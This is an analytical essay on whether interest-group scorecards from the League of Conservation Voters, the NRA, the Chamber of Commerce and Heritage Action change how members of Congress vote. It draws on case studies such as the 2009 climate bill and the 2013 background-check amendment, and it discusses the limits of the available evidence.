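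The design is also relevant to the scorecard, although it doesn't test the scorecard's effect. LCV grades narrowly elected Democrats and Republicans on the same votes and sends them the same warning letters, so any gap in their voting persists despite the grading. In *Seeing Like a District*, Bertoli and Hazlett caution that such comparisons are easy to misread. They can show what follows when a district elects a Democrat instead of a Republican. But the two winners also differ in their convictions, donors, allies and party leaders, and the comparison can't show which of these differences produced the gap.

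Karol made a simpler comparison between senators from the same state but different parties. They have the same constituents, yet the gap between their scores was about as large as the gap between the parties in the whole Senate throughout his study period, 1969 to 2016. A more recent example is Wisconsin, where in 2025 Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, scored 97 and Ron Johnson, a Republican, scored 0.

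He also estimated how much each of several characteristics of House members and their districts contributed to LCV scores, holding the others constant.

| Difference between two House members | Difference in LCV score, 1971–72 | Difference in LCV score, 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat instead of Republican | +9.6 | +79.8 |
| District 10 points more Democratic in the presidential vote | +8.3 | +2.0 |
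| One percentage point more of local employment in energy and mining | −3.8 | −0.5 |
| Attended an elite college | +8.9 | +3.4 |

In 1971–72 these and the other characteristics in Karol's model explained 54 percent of the variation in scores. By 2015–16 they explained 96 percent, and party accounted for most of that. Karol could no longer distinguish the effect of the energy industry's local importance from zero.

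Senate Republicans voted with the League of Conservation Voters on about 3 percent of scored votes in 2025, so scoring can have moved at most that share of their votes to the League's side.

There is no such ceiling for Democrats, because the scorecard could in principle have caused any number of their votes for LCV's position. But Democratic leaders' scores averaged 97 in the Senate and 99 in the House, so on most scored votes the party was already asking its members to vote as LCV wanted. On those votes, a grade can make a difference only if a Democrat is inclined to vote against both the party and LCV.

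LCV may still have helped shape the party line. Younger and more educated voters are still more likely to support environmental regulation, but among members of Congress, age and education now barely predict votes. Karol tentatively infers that some members aren't voting their convictions. He points to the activists, donors and interest groups in each party's coalition, and LCV has been part of the Democratic one since at least 1980, when it endorsed Jimmy Carter over Ronald Reagan. If environmental groups spent forty years making it harder for a Democrat with a score of 50 to win a nomination, Karol's table would show that as an effect of party. That would be real influence, but it would come from all of the groups' political work, including the scorecard.

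LCV's own numbers suggest that much of the change came from replacing members. Six new senators it endorsed in 2008 all scored 100 in 2009, while their predecessors had an average lifetime score of 23. In the House, 22 new members it endorsed averaged 90, while their predecessors had averaged 34. One-year and lifetime scores aren't strictly comparable, and these candidates might have won without LCV. Still, pressure on the old members could not plausibly have raised their scores by 56 or 77 points. This also fits Matsusaka's conclusion that elections mostly work by selecting people who then vote their ideology.

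### The 2009 climate bill

If the scorecard changes votes, it should do so on close roll calls that members know LCV cares about a great deal. The June 2009 House vote on the American Clean Energy and Security Act met these conditions. The bill, called Waxman–Markey after its sponsors, would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. LCV said it would cut emissions by 17 percent by 2020 and 83 percent by 2050.

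On Tuesday, June 23, LCV wrote to every member of the House that it would not endorse anyone in the 2010 elections who voted against final passage. It had never made such a threat before. Its Connecticut affiliate reprinted the announcement in *Read the National League's statement, released June 23, for yourself* (2009). Davidson (2009), reporting for Mother Jones, called the threat "a fairly radical step" for a mainstream green group. That Friday the House passed the bill, 219 to 212. It would have failed, 215 to 216, if four yes votes had been no votes, so LCV's threat would have decided the outcome if it changed as few as four votes.

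Eight Republicans voted for the bill and 44 Democrats voted against it. Karol calls the eight pivotal, since defections by Democrats from energy-producing states had left the party short of votes. Most of the eight represented places that Barack Obama had carried in 2008. Mike Castle, for example, held Delaware's only House seat. He scored 57 that year, and because LCV counted the climate vote twice, he sided with it on six of the other twelve votes. An endorsement might sway a Republican who agreed with LCV that often, but Castle also represented a Democratic-leaning state, which was reason enough to vote for a climate bill.

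Most of the Democrats who voted no came from districts that John McCain had carried, and many of those districts depended on coal, oil or farming. Hill Heat's *CBO Releases Analysis of Waxman-Markey* (2009) reported that John Salazar of Colorado, who counted himself among "us oil-patch Democrats", had already said he didn't think he could support the bill as it stood. He voted no despite receiving LCV's letter. A few liberals, such as Dennis Kucinich of Ohio, thought the bill was too weak. Friends of the Earth gave them some political cover by calling it a step backward, according to The Nation's *Friends of the Earth Score Energy Bill as "Step Backward"*, so a member who wanted to look green could find environmentalists on both sides.

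The researchers Kahn and Cragg had ranked members of the previous Congress by how likely they were to support climate legislation. They combined three votes from LCV's 2007 scorecard with each district's household income, ideology and carbon emissions, according to Hill Heat's *The Carbon Nine Determine Waxman-Markey's Fate*. Before LCV threatened anybody, their ranking showed where a majority would be hard to build.

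Nick Rahall of West Virginia shows that a legislator's district could outweigh the LCV score. Rahall, a Democrat who chaired the Natural Resources Committee, sided with his coal-mining district and voted against the climate bill, the vote LCV cared about most. A no vote lost a member two of the 14 points available, so Rahall, who scored 86 percent in 2009, must have sided with LCV on everything else. Steny Hoyer, the Democratic majority leader, voted for the bill and also scored 86 percent, so their scores alone don't show that they voted differently on it.

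LCV had tried more personal pressure a month earlier. SEJ's *LCV Targets Reps Voting 'No' on Climate Bill* reported that after the bill's committee vote in May, LCV and its allies ran television advertisements in the districts of two Democrats and a Republican who had voted no. The Democrats, John Barrow of Georgia and Mike Ross of Arkansas, voted no again on the floor. The advertisements evidently didn't change their votes, though they may have deterred other members from voting no.

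None of this shows whether the threat worked. LCV sent its letter to every member, so there is no group of similar members who voted without receiving it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi and the White House were also pushing hard for the bill. The vote came three days after the letter, and a member who switched to yes that week could have been responding to LCV, Pelosi or the White House. The members who most wanted an endorsement were also likely to have voters who cared about the climate. Voting yes didn't guarantee an endorsement either, because LCV could still consider other factors, as it usually did.

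Party leaders complicate matters further because they often let members from difficult districts vote no once they have enough votes to win. Suppose LCV's letter persuaded a wavering suburban Democrat, and Pelosi then released a Democrat from a coal district who had reluctantly promised her a yes. LCV would have changed a vote, but the total would still be 219. Without the letter, leaders might have found the missing votes among the 44 Democrats they had let vote no.

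The public roll call records only final votes, so the most useful evidence would be the leaders' private counts of how members intended to vote, taken just before and just after June 23. If several members who cared about LCV's endorsement moved from undecided to yes overnight, while comparable members who didn't care about it stayed undecided, the letter would be a good explanation for the change.

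### Scores as a measuring instrument

Scholars have mostly used LCV's scores to measure environmental voting, and then tried to explain that voting by factors other than the scorecard. Kim and Urpelainen built their public dataset, *Roll Call Votes on Environmental Issues by the U.S. Congress, 1971-2013* (2017), from LCV's records. Ard's *Another avenue of action* (2020) uses 304 House votes from LCV to study how voting relates to donations from industries that oppose climate policy. *Economic Interests, Partisan Politics, and Environmental Polarization* uses environmental votes from 1971 to 2016 to separate the influence of economic interests from that of party.

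This work treats the score as a record of how members behave on environmental questions, so it doesn't separate out any effect of LCV's own pressure. The resulting error is probably tiny on party-line votes, but it could matter for members like Castle.

A researcher could compare scored votes that LCV warned members about by letter with any that it scored without one. The same panel approved both sets, so they should be more alike than scored and unscored votes in general. The researcher would focus on Democrats from energy districts and Republicans from Democratic-leaning ones. Party pressure would still be a problem, since LCV is likely to send letters about the biggest fights. LCV also settles the final list after seeing how everyone voted, so the researcher would have to include votes that LCV sent a letter about but left off the scorecard.

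## The National Rifle Association's grades

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known gun owners' group in the United States, offers a better chance than the LCV's environmental scorecard to see what members of Congress will do to keep a good grade, since few Republicans now have an LCV score worth protecting. Until about 2012, dozens of Democrats in Congress had an A from the NRA while their party often wanted them to vote against the group's position. The NRA also announced that it would score some votes that weren't directly about guns, such as votes on judges. When a senator from Montana votes for a gun rights bill, it's probably because Montana has a lot of gun owners, who would care about the bill with or without a grade. That explanation is weaker for a vote on a judge, so such votes come closer to testing the effect of the grade itself.

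### Letters instead of percentages

The NRA's political action committee, the Political Victory Fund (NRA-PVF), grades candidates from A+ to F. According to NRA-PVF's *What the Grades Mean* (2015), an A+ requires an excellent voting record and "a vigorous effort to promote and defend the Second Amendment", the constitutional right to bear arms. A solid record of support earns an A. A candidate with a B is generally pro-gun but may have backed some restrictions, and a C is "not necessarily a passing grade". A D means the NRA expects the candidate to vote against its position on key issues "regardless of public statements". An F goes to a "true enemy of gun owners' rights".

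Candidates with no voting record can earn an AQ, a grade based only on their answers to the NRA's questionnaire. Those who refuse to answer get a question mark, which the NRA says is often a sign of indifference or hostility. To assess newcomers, the NRA also reads campaign literature and listens to local gun owners, according to the *NRA-PVF Endorsement Policy* (2010) from NRA-ILA, its lobbying arm.

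The NRA can grade both candidates in a race, whereas LCV can calculate a percentage only for people who have cast votes. An incumbent whose grade drops to a C may face a challenger with an AQ, and gun owners can compare the two. The NRA usually waits until shortly before an election to publish its grades, partly because there are "still votes to be graded", and prints them in its members' magazines.

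The definitions include no formula or list of votes, so nobody outside the NRA can work out whether one vote will turn an A into a B. By comparison, a House member who cast one wrong vote out of LCV's 32 in 2025 could calculate that it lowered their score by about 3 points. Without a formula, a nervous member might treat every announced vote as decisive, while a confident one might expect forgiveness. The Lawrence Journal-World's *NRA fails to sway senators on Sotomayor* reports that when Senator Ben Nelson, a Nebraska Democrat, was asked in 2009 whether he worried about ruining his perfect rating, he answered, "I'd probably have a good rating regardless."

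The NRA also supports pro-gun incumbents over pro-gun challengers, whatever their party, because "voting records trump statements" (NRA-ILA 2010). A rural Democrat who kept an A could therefore expect the group not to help the Republican challenger, or even to endorse the Democrat.

### What the NRA's support is worth

The NRA gives candidates little money directly. Its committee can contribute at most $5,000 per election to a federal candidate, according to FactCheck.org's *National Rifle Association*. Brennan (2012) reported for CNN that it gave to 26 House Democrats in the 2012 cycle, an average of about $2,100 each. The group can spend far more on its own campaigns, but these often fail. Colorado Pols, a partisan blog, reported that less than one percent of the money the group spent in 2012 went to races that ended the way it wanted. The presidential race skews that figure, because over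 $7 million of the spending was against Barack Obama, who won.

The NRA's fearsome reputation dates mostly from 1994, when Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons". *Clinton Gun Ban Both Cause, Victim Of Dems' Loss Of Power* (San Francisco Chronicle, 2004) reports that at least 20 Democrats who had voted for the ban lost their seats that year, including House Speaker Tom Foley. But Republicans gained more than 50 House seats, and many of the 20 would have lost anyway. A Democratic strategist told The American Prospect (2001) that Republicans had given the NRA polling data and lists of vulnerable Democrats. If so, the NRA was targeting Democrats who were already likely to lose, and crediting it with their defeats exaggerates its influence.

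*The Impact of Political Interests in the 1994 and 1996 Congressional Elections* (Kenny, McBurnett and Bordua, 2004) models the vote in contested House races to estimate the effect of an NRA endorsement. In 1994, endorsements helped Republican challengers most and Democrats much less. In 1996, the effects were much smaller for everyone. The NRA could add to a swing toward the Republicans but couldn't protect the Democrats it endorsed from one. ThinkProgress' *The Myth of NRA Dominance Part III* puts the 1994 benefit for Republican challengers at about 2 points and reports a similar benefit for 2004 to 2010.

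These results suggest that a Democrat had more to lose from a bad grade than to gain from a good one, because the endorsement helped Democrats little but could give a Republican challenger 2 points. That was a reason to keep an A in a close district, but 2 points would not have changed the outcome in most districts.

Legislators may also fear the NRA's members more than its endorsement. Lacombe (2021) argues in *A Culmination and a Crossroads* that the NRA advanced its agenda by building a shared identity around gun ownership, partly through its firearms programs. In Good Authority's *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership*, he describes comparing the group's editorials from 1930 to 2008 with letters to four newspapers. Nearly three-quarters of the editorials framed gun regulation as an attack on gun owners' identity, and nearly two-thirds of the pro-gun letters also used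 identity language.

The NRA may have borrowed some of that language from gun owners, so the resemblance doesn't prove that it created the identity. Lacombe and Howat found in surveys that people with a strong gun-owner identity were more inclined to act against gun regulation, whether or not they owned guns. Contact with the NRA predicted a stronger identity, though people who already felt strongly were presumably more likely to seek out the group. Exit polls from the 1994 governors' races showed that gun owners voted differently from other voters even where the NRA had endorsed nobody.

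If Lacombe is right, letter grades are a small part of the NRA's power. Another group could easily grade legislators too, but it would lack the millions of people who already think of themselves as gun owners under attack.

### Two Supreme Court nominations

The table lists the votes discussed below. It counts the Democrats who sided with the NRA and the Republicans who didn't.

| Vote | Result | Democrats with the NRA | Republicans against the NRA |
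|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed-carry amendment, July 2009 | 58–39, failed (60 needed) | 20 | 2 |
| Sotomayor confirmation, August 2009 | 68–31, confirmed | 0 | 9 |
| Kagan confirmation, August 2010 | 63–37, confirmed | 1 | 5 |
| Criminal contempt, Eric Holder, June 2012 | 255–67, passed | 17 | 2 |
| Background check amendment, April 2013 | 54–46, failed (60 needed) | 4, plus one procedural vote | 4 |
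| Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, June 2022, Senate | 65–33, passed | 0 | 15 |
| The same act, House | 234–193, passed | 0 | 14 |

A 2009 Senate amendment would have let people with a concealed-carry permit from one state carry a hidden gun in most others. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 111th Congress* (2009) shows that 20 Democrats voted for it, mostly from rural, Western and Southern states. The next day the NRA wrote to senators that it would count the vote on Sonia Sotomayor, Obama's first Supreme Court nominee, in its candidate evaluations. The Committee for Justice's *The NRA Will Score Sotomayor Vote* (2009) predicted that no Democrat from a red or purple state could defy gun owners and win reelection.

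All 20 Democratic senators who had voted with the NRA on guns defied it two weeks later by voting to confirm Sotomayor. They included Montana's Max Baucus, who had an A+ from the NRA, and Jon Tester, who had an A. The prospect of a lower grade didn't sway any of them when their party was on the other side and the vote wasn't directly about guns.

The case that the NRA influenced Republicans is stronger. The Lawrence Journal-World named four possible supporters of Sotomayor who came out against her after the NRA's announcement and cited gun rights as an important reason: Orrin Hatch, Saxby Chambliss, Johnny Isakson and Kay Bailey Hutchison. But opposing her had few consequences for them in the Senate, since her confirmation was certain. *The Sotomayor Vote* (Dorf, 2009) called the vote "a kind of freebie for Republicans". The senators may also have been more comfortable citing guns in public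 than party loyalty.

Turtle Talk's *Linda Greenhouse on Supreme Court Nominations and the Gun Lobby* (2012) quotes a column in which Greenhouse wrote that Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell feared losing his members and asked the NRA to oppose Sotomayor and score the vote. McConnell's aides denied that he had pressured the group, though other people told reporters that he clearly wanted the vote scored. If Greenhouse is right, the NRA's notice served partly to enforce party discipline, and comparing scored and unscored votes would credit the NRA with some of McConnell's influence.

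The NRA gave the same warning in 2010 about Elena Kagan, Obama's second nominee. Five Republicans voted for Kagan, down from nine for Sotomayor, and all five had also backed Sotomayor. The NRA scored both votes, so scoring can't easily explain the drop. Kit Bond and George Voinovich voted for Sotomayor and against Kagan, although both were about to retire and a grade couldn't hurt them in another election.

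Opposition parties had begun to turn against nominees before the NRA began scoring their confirmation votes. Half of Senate Democrats voted for John Roberts in 2005, but only four voted for Samuel Alito a few months later. The NRA had scored neither vote, since Sotomayor's was the first judicial nomination it scored, according to a Greenhouse column saved by News Sniffer.

Ben Nelson, who had voted for Sotomayor despite the NRA's warning, was the only Democrat to vote against Kagan. Roll Call's *NRA Opposition to Kagan Could Sway Moderate Democrats* (2010) had named him as the most likely to defect, particularly if Democratic leaders had votes to spare, which they did. The NRA's grade may have influenced him, but he also had other reasons to distance himself from Obama. He represented a conservative state, and between the two confirmation votes he had angered many Nebraskans by voting for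 the president's health care law. His vote against Kagan also went against the AFL-CIO, whose *Confirmation of Elena Kagan to the U.S. Supreme Court* (2010) listed a vote for her as good for working people.

In 2012 the NRA attacked Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, for voting to confirm Sotomayor, PolitiFact reported. He won reelection that year.

### The Holder contempt vote

In June 2012 the House voted to hold Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt for withholding documents about Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents let smugglers buy guns, hoping to trace them. In a letter to the House, the NRA linked the dispute to "an anti-gun agenda" and said it would count the vote in its evaluations. Seventeen Democrats voted for criminal contempt, including Collin Peterson and Tim Walz, who represented rural districts in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *House votes to hold attorney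 general in contempt* (2012).

NRA money and a threatened seat together predicted a vote for contempt much better than NRA money alone. Brennan found that all 17 Democrats who voted for contempt had received NRA contributions within the last two election cycles. The Republican campaign committee had also targeted every one of them for defeat. Of the 26 House Democrats who had received NRA money in the 2012 cycle, 12 abstained or voted against contempt, and none of those 12 was in a notably competitive race.

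That pattern fits the theory that grades matter when an election is close, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that Democrats in conservative districts wanted to be seen opposing Obama. About half of the Democrats who voted for contempt had also voted against his health care law, including John Barrow and Mike Ross, who had opposed the 2009 climate bill despite LCV's advertisements. The elections analyst David Wasserman told Brennan that the contempt vote was a "fairly low-cost way" to show independence, because the resolution was going to pass anyway.

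Jason Altmire of Pennsylvania had already lost his primary, so the grade could no longer affect his reelection, but he still voted for contempt. He said he wanted to be consistent, because in 2008 he had voted to hold one of George W. Bush's aides in contempt for refusing to cooperate with Congress. If he had still been running, his vote would have looked just like a response to the NRA's letter.

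Most Democrats walked out instead of voting. The political scientist Gregory Koger, quoted by Mother Jones, pointed out that this let them oppose the resolution without casting a "nay" that the NRA would mark against them. Black members led the walkout as a protest, and many of those who joined surely had no good grade to protect. But the scoring may have led a few moderates to walk out when they would otherwise have voted no. A study that counted only members who switched from no to yes would miss that effect.

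### The 2013 background check amendment

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat with an A from the NRA, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, then proposed extending background checks to gun shows and online sales. According to NBC News, quoted in The Rural Blog (2013), the two thought the NRA had tacitly agreed not to oppose them. The NRA instead told senators that it would count their votes in its grades, and the amendment got 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

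"If they hadn't scored it, we'd have gotten 70 votes," Manchin said the next day. The amendment had 55 supporters, including the majority leader, Harry Reid, who had switched to no only so that he could bring it back. Manchin was therefore claiming that the scoring had changed about 15 votes, and five more would have been enough to pass the amendment.

Manchin had counted votes for weeks and knew these senators well, so his view deserves some weight, but he was also looking for someone to blame for the defeat of an amendment he had sponsored. AP's *Gun control sponsor says NRA scorecard killed bill* reports that he also attributed the defeat to some senators wanting to look conservative because they might soon vote for gay rights or immigration reform. Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) reported that most supporters had given up hours before the vote. A senator who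 expected the amendment to fail could vote no to protect a grade without affecting the outcome. So the scoring could have lost Manchin several votes even if the amendment would have failed without it.

Public opinion doesn't explain the no votes well. In polls taken before the amendment existed, between 74 and 85 percent of NRA members or people in their households favored universal background checks, according to PolitiFact. Many readers of the grades probably agreed with Manchin on the policy. But a member who saw in the magazine that a senator had dropped from an A to a C might not know which vote had lowered the grade.

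Apart from Reid, the Democrats who voted no were Baucus, Mark Begich of Alaska, Mark Pryor of Arkansas and Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota, whose states had all voted for Mitt Romney in 2012. Three of the four Republicans who voted yes came from states that Obama had carried. Constituency therefore explains much, but not all, of the pattern. Montana's two Democrats, who had both voted with the NRA on concealed carry and against it on Sotomayor, split on background checks. Tester, who had just won another six-year term, voted yes, and Baucus, whose term was about to end, voted no.

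Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019), in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, tested whether elections cause such differences more generally. Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats are up for election every two years, so at any gun vote some senators are much closer to an election than others. Democrats in the last two years of their terms sided with gun owners more often than other Democrats, by 7 to 8.5 percentage points. When the researchers compared each senator only with his or her own earlier votes, the difference was about 10 points. They found no such change among Democrats who were retiring or held very safe seats, or among Republicans.

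This is good evidence that fear of gun owners changes votes. It is compatible with Matsusaka's finding that legislators in competitive seats don't follow their districts more closely, because he measured majority opinion. A senator who opposes background checks to please a determined minority is voting against majority opinion.

However, if 20 Democrats are in the last two years of their terms, a shift of 7 to 10 percentage points amounts to only one or two votes on a typical roll call, far fewer than Manchin's 15. The study also can't isolate the effect of the NRA's grades, because it measures the effect of an approaching election and takes its list of votes from Gun Owners of America, a different group. Even without the NRA's grades, gun owners might have learned about a vote from the news or the senator's opponent.

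Begich and Pryor voted no, as the NRA wanted, but lost their seats in 2014. Kay Hagan of North Carolina and Mary Landrieu of Louisiana voted yes and also lost that year. Baucus announced his retirement within a week of the vote.

### The 2022 gun law and the loss of A-rated Democrats

In June 2022, after mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act over the NRA's opposition. The law tightened checks on gun buyers under 21 and paid for state crisis programs, including "red flag" laws that let courts temporarily take guns from dangerous people. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it, including seven who had voted against background checks in 2013, when only four Republicans voted yes.

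The NRA's loss of influence is one possible reason, but the law was also milder than the 2013 amendment and did not affect most private sales. The election calendar also made the law easier to support, since four of the 15 were retiring and only two, Lisa Murkowski and Todd Young, faced voters that November. McConnell, who in 2009 had reportedly wanted the NRA's help to keep his members in line, voted for the law too, which made it politically safer for them to vote against the NRA. House Republicans had no such protection because their leaders opposed the bill, and only 14 of more than 200 supported it.

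The NRA was in poor shape by then. New York's attorney general had sued it in 2020 over its leaders' spending, and Lacombe wrote the next year that 2020 might prove a turning point for the group. In 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, its longtime head, had misused millions of dollars of the group's money. But opponents were already describing the NRA as broke and losing members in 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRA's Still Flexing Its Muscle as Some Question Its Influence*.

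A more lasting change is that few Democrats still have a good grade to lose. Of the 20 who voted for the concealed-carry amendment in 2009, only Michael Bennet and Mark Warner were still in the Senate at the start of 2025, and Republicans held 14 of the 20 seats. Many Democrats now have reason to want a bad grade. PolitiFact reported that Bernie Sanders cited his D-minus when critics called him soft on guns during his presidential campaign. Walz had an A while he represented rural southern Minnesota, but the NRA gave him an F when he ran for governor and supported a ban on assault weapons.

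The NRA is therefore now most likely to change votes among Republicans, though most of them already agree with it. A Republican who supports a new gun restriction may still fear a primary challenger with an AQ. If Lacombe is right about identity, that fear could outlast the NRA's troubles, because the voters who care most about guns would remain and another group could grade candidates for them.

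## The Chamber of Commerce and Heritage Action: announcing scored votes in advance

Manchin's claim that the NRA cost him about 15 votes was one senator's guess about one amendment. Roberts and Bell analyzed more generally how parties, elections and interest groups affect Senate roll calls. Party leaders usually got the result they wanted, but some senators were willing to break with their party when particular groups announced they would score the vote. This is probably the most direct evidence that advance notice changes votes in Congress. Roberts and Bell don't name the groups or say how many senators defected in their abstract, so this evidence supports only the claim that some announcements move some senators.

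When a senator breaks with party leaders on a vote that a group has said it will score, obedience to those leaders can't explain the vote. That rules out one of the explanations that made the effect of LCV's threat over the 2009 climate bill so hard to judge. But the senator may have agreed with the group all along, and groups often announce scoring on bills that already divide a party.

Suppose a party has 45 senators. On routine votes, 2 of them break with their leaders. On bills that divide the party, 10 do, whether or not a group announces that it will score the vote. If a group announces scoring only on the divisive bills, a researcher will find 10 defections per vote with notice and 2 without, and the notice will seem to have caused the eight extra defections even though it had no effect.

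Researchers can also underestimate the effect of a notice. A group may announce that it will score a vote because its allies are about to support a bill it opposes. If 30 of the 45 senators would have voted for the bill and the notice cuts that to 25, the researcher sees 25 senators ignoring the group and may conclude that the notice had no effect, even though it changed five votes.

Comparing only bills that were equally divisive before the announcement would help with both problems, but researchers would also need to know what party leaders were doing. Ramey (2026), in *Measuring party loyalty*, argues that most methods of measuring party influence don't properly separate it from members' own preferences. Much of the difficulty is working out which roll calls leaders care about and how they want members to vote. Interest groups that announce scored votes in advance are easier to study because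 they make both public.

Harbridge-Young and Snead found that interest groups oppose their own party's leaders more often when that party holds the majority. A likely reason is that a majority has to fund the government and raise the debt limit, while a minority can vote against whatever its allies dislike. If a party disagrees with its allies more after winning a majority, the cause may therefore be the different kinds of bills it votes on rather than less attention to its allies.

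### The Chamber's letters and its 2019 change

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has rated members of Congress since 1965, according to its *How They Voted*. The Chamber counts only votes on which it has formally stated a position, so no member can lose points on a surprise vote. This is fair to members, but it means researchers can't compare the Chamber's announced votes with unannounced ones that it also scored. They could make that comparison with the Club for Growth's scorecard, because the Club sometimes scores votes without sending an alert.

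The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Congress that it would keep sending ordinary letters of support or opposition as well as "key vote letters". In both, the Chamber states its position, but in a key-vote letter it also warns members that the vote matters to their grade. If members responded more to key-vote letters than to ordinary ones on similar bills, the warning would be a better explanation for their votes than the information about the Chamber's position. The Chamber presumably saves key-vote letters for its biggest fights, though, so similar bills might be hard to find.

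Reporters and business groups describe the practice as a way to pressure legislators. BuzzFeed News reported that groups such as the NRA and the Chamber use key votes as a threat to keep moderates and potential compromisers in line. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, tells its members that it reminds legislators that their votes are "monitored and reported back" (NFIB, 2026).

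Until 2019, the Chamber scored legislators only on their votes. Votes now make up 80 percent of the score, with the rest split between cosponsoring the bills the Chamber asks for and cosponsoring bills from the other party. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) said it wanted the change to reward compromise at a time of "partisan paralysis".

The change made each vote less important to the grade. If the Chamber scores ten votes in a year, voting against its position once used to lower a member's score by 10 points and now lowers it by 8. A member who rises from the bottom to the top of the party's ranking on either kind of cosponsorship can gain up to 10 points. That member could vote against the Chamber on a tax bill and recover the points by cosponsoring other members' bills. The bills from the other party don't have to concern business, as long as the Chamber hasn't formally opposed them.

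The lifetime score is an unweighted average of the annual scores, so a vote also counts for more in a year with few scored votes. One vote moves a ten-year average by 1.6 points if there are 5 scored votes that year, and by 0.4 points if there are 20.

The Chamber had publicly called for cooperation on climate change, but its scorecard didn't reflect this goal, according to an analysis by the World Resources Institute, an environmental think tank, reported in Boise State Public Radio's *U.S. Chamber Of Commerce Didn't Give Lawmakers Credit For Backing Climate Bills* (2020). So a Republican who wanted a better grade from the Chamber had no reason to support a climate bill.

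The Chamber says that members bring up their scores on the floor, in hearings and on the campaign trail, and that many take pride in them. A good score is evidently a useful signal to voters and donors, so members have some reason to protect it.

### Would credit for cosponsoring bring in more cosponsors?

The best evidence on cosponsorship comes from the bills that Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues traced through members' letters to one another. They measured how well connected a group was using the briefs that outside organizations file in Supreme Court cases. They treated two groups as connected if both had signed the same brief, and gave more weight to connections with well-connected groups.

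A typical bill endorsed only by unconnected groups had a predicted 33 cosponsors. One endorsement from a fairly well-connected group, such as the Anti-Defamation League, raised the prediction to 38, and one from a group at the center of the network, such as Planned Parenthood, raised it to 51. A sponsor would have needed 61 endorsements from groups with no more than average connections to match that.

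A well-connected endorser no longer gave a bill a direct advantage later in the process, and the number of endorsers predicted passage only weakly. The predicted chance of passing the House was 9 percent with no endorsements, 10 percent with ten and 20 percent with 75.

The Chamber endorsed 67 of the bills, more than almost any other group, yet its connection score was barely above the minimum. The National Education Association, which endorsed the most, scored slightly higher than the Anti-Defamation League. Court briefs are probably a poor guide to the Chamber's standing in Congress, because the model, taken literally, implies that its endorsement attracted hardly any more cosponsors than an obscure charity's. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues acknowledge that some groups, such as veterans' organizations, can be influential without working in broad coalitions.

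Their data end in 2010, nine years before the Chamber started giving credit for cosponsorship. A researcher could test the effect of the new rule by comparing how many cosponsors Chamber-endorsed bills attracted before and after 2019, then subtracting the change for similar bills endorsed by business groups that kept their old rules. The Chamber's endorsement carried the same information in both periods, so an extra rise after 2019 would suggest that legislators were responding to the grade. Because Democrats took control of the House that same year, the researcher would have to compare bills from the same party and on the same subjects.

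Even a clear rise in cosponsors might not mean that the Chamber had changed any votes, since most bills never come to one.

### Why business groups give high ratings

Business groups tend to give senators higher ratings than other groups do. Chand and Schreckhise (2013), in *Keeping score on congress*, used each group's average rating of all senators as a measure of its satisfaction with the Senate. They took the high averages from business groups to suggest that business more often gets what it wants from Congress.

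*In defense of the lowly scorecard* (Chand, Schreckhise and Parry, 2014) extended the comparison to 105,893 ratings that 249 organizations issued between 1999 and 2010. Public interest groups were the least satisfied whichever party controlled the Senate. Unions gave higher ratings when Democrats were in charge. Business and professional associations were generally more satisfied, except in 2009 and 2010, when Democrats had a large majority.

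A high average score shows that many senators voted the way a group wanted, but the group may not have influenced any of them. Many senators favored lower taxes and lighter regulation long before a lobbyist visited them. The average also depends on which votes the group chooses to score. If a business group scores a trade bill it supports and the bill passes 85 to 15, senators average 85 percent on that vote, even if nobody lobbied for it.

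A high average also doesn't mean success. A group that wins a vote 51 to 49 gets an average of 51 from it, while a group whose bill falls one vote short of the 60 it needs gets 59. Changing the two votes that decide a close bill would raise the group's average on it by only two points, far too little to explain a consistent gap between business and everyone else.

The drop in satisfaction in 2009 and 2010 also seems to have come mainly from elections that brought in more Democrats. Business groups had the same scorecards and lobbyists as before. If grades could keep senators loyal regardless of party, satisfaction should have fallen less.

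Resources don't explain the ratings well either. Chand, Schreckhise and Parry found no relationship between a group's satisfaction and its membership, money or political spending, and neither did Chand (2013) in *Interest Group Scorecards and Legislative Satisfaction*. The earlier article by Chand and Schreckhise found that well-funded groups with narrow missions were more satisfied than larger ones with broad public missions. If threats backed by money or members produced the high ratings, larger and richer groups should generally have been more satisfied. But those groups may take on harder fights, which would lower their averages, so the lack of a relationship doesn't rule out influence.

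### Heritage Action against its own party's leaders

Heritage Action was founded in 2010 as the political partner of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It set out to make Republican leaders uncomfortable, whereas most of the Chamber's positions suited them. Its communications director, Dan Holler, said a group couldn't necessarily win in Washington anymore without organizing people elsewhere, according to the Washington Examiner's *Heritage Action, a New Face of Lobbying*.

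The group's scorecard was part of that plan. When Heritage Action (2011) introduced it, the scorecard covered 30 votes in the House and 19 in the Senate, and only 13 senators and 27 representatives scored above 85 percent. The group updated the scores almost immediately after each vote. A former Heritage official told the news outlet NOTUS that the group wanted members to hear from their constituents in real time. The quick updates also meant that Heritage Action couldn't wait until the end of the year and then leave out votes that had embarrassed its allies.

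Heritage Action angered leaders most by scoring procedural votes. The majority party expects all its members to support the rule for debating a bill, even if they dislike the bill. A former Republican leadership aide told NOTUS that most scorecards counted only the final vote, while Heritage Action graded "the entire process". The aide said that when the group began scoring votes on these rules, it exposed that leaders could not control the floor.

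Rule votes are a promising place to look for an effect because members rarely break with their party on them, so even a few defections after an announcement would stand out. But Heritage Action had reason to score rules for bills that conservatives already hated, and some conservatives might have defected without the announcement.

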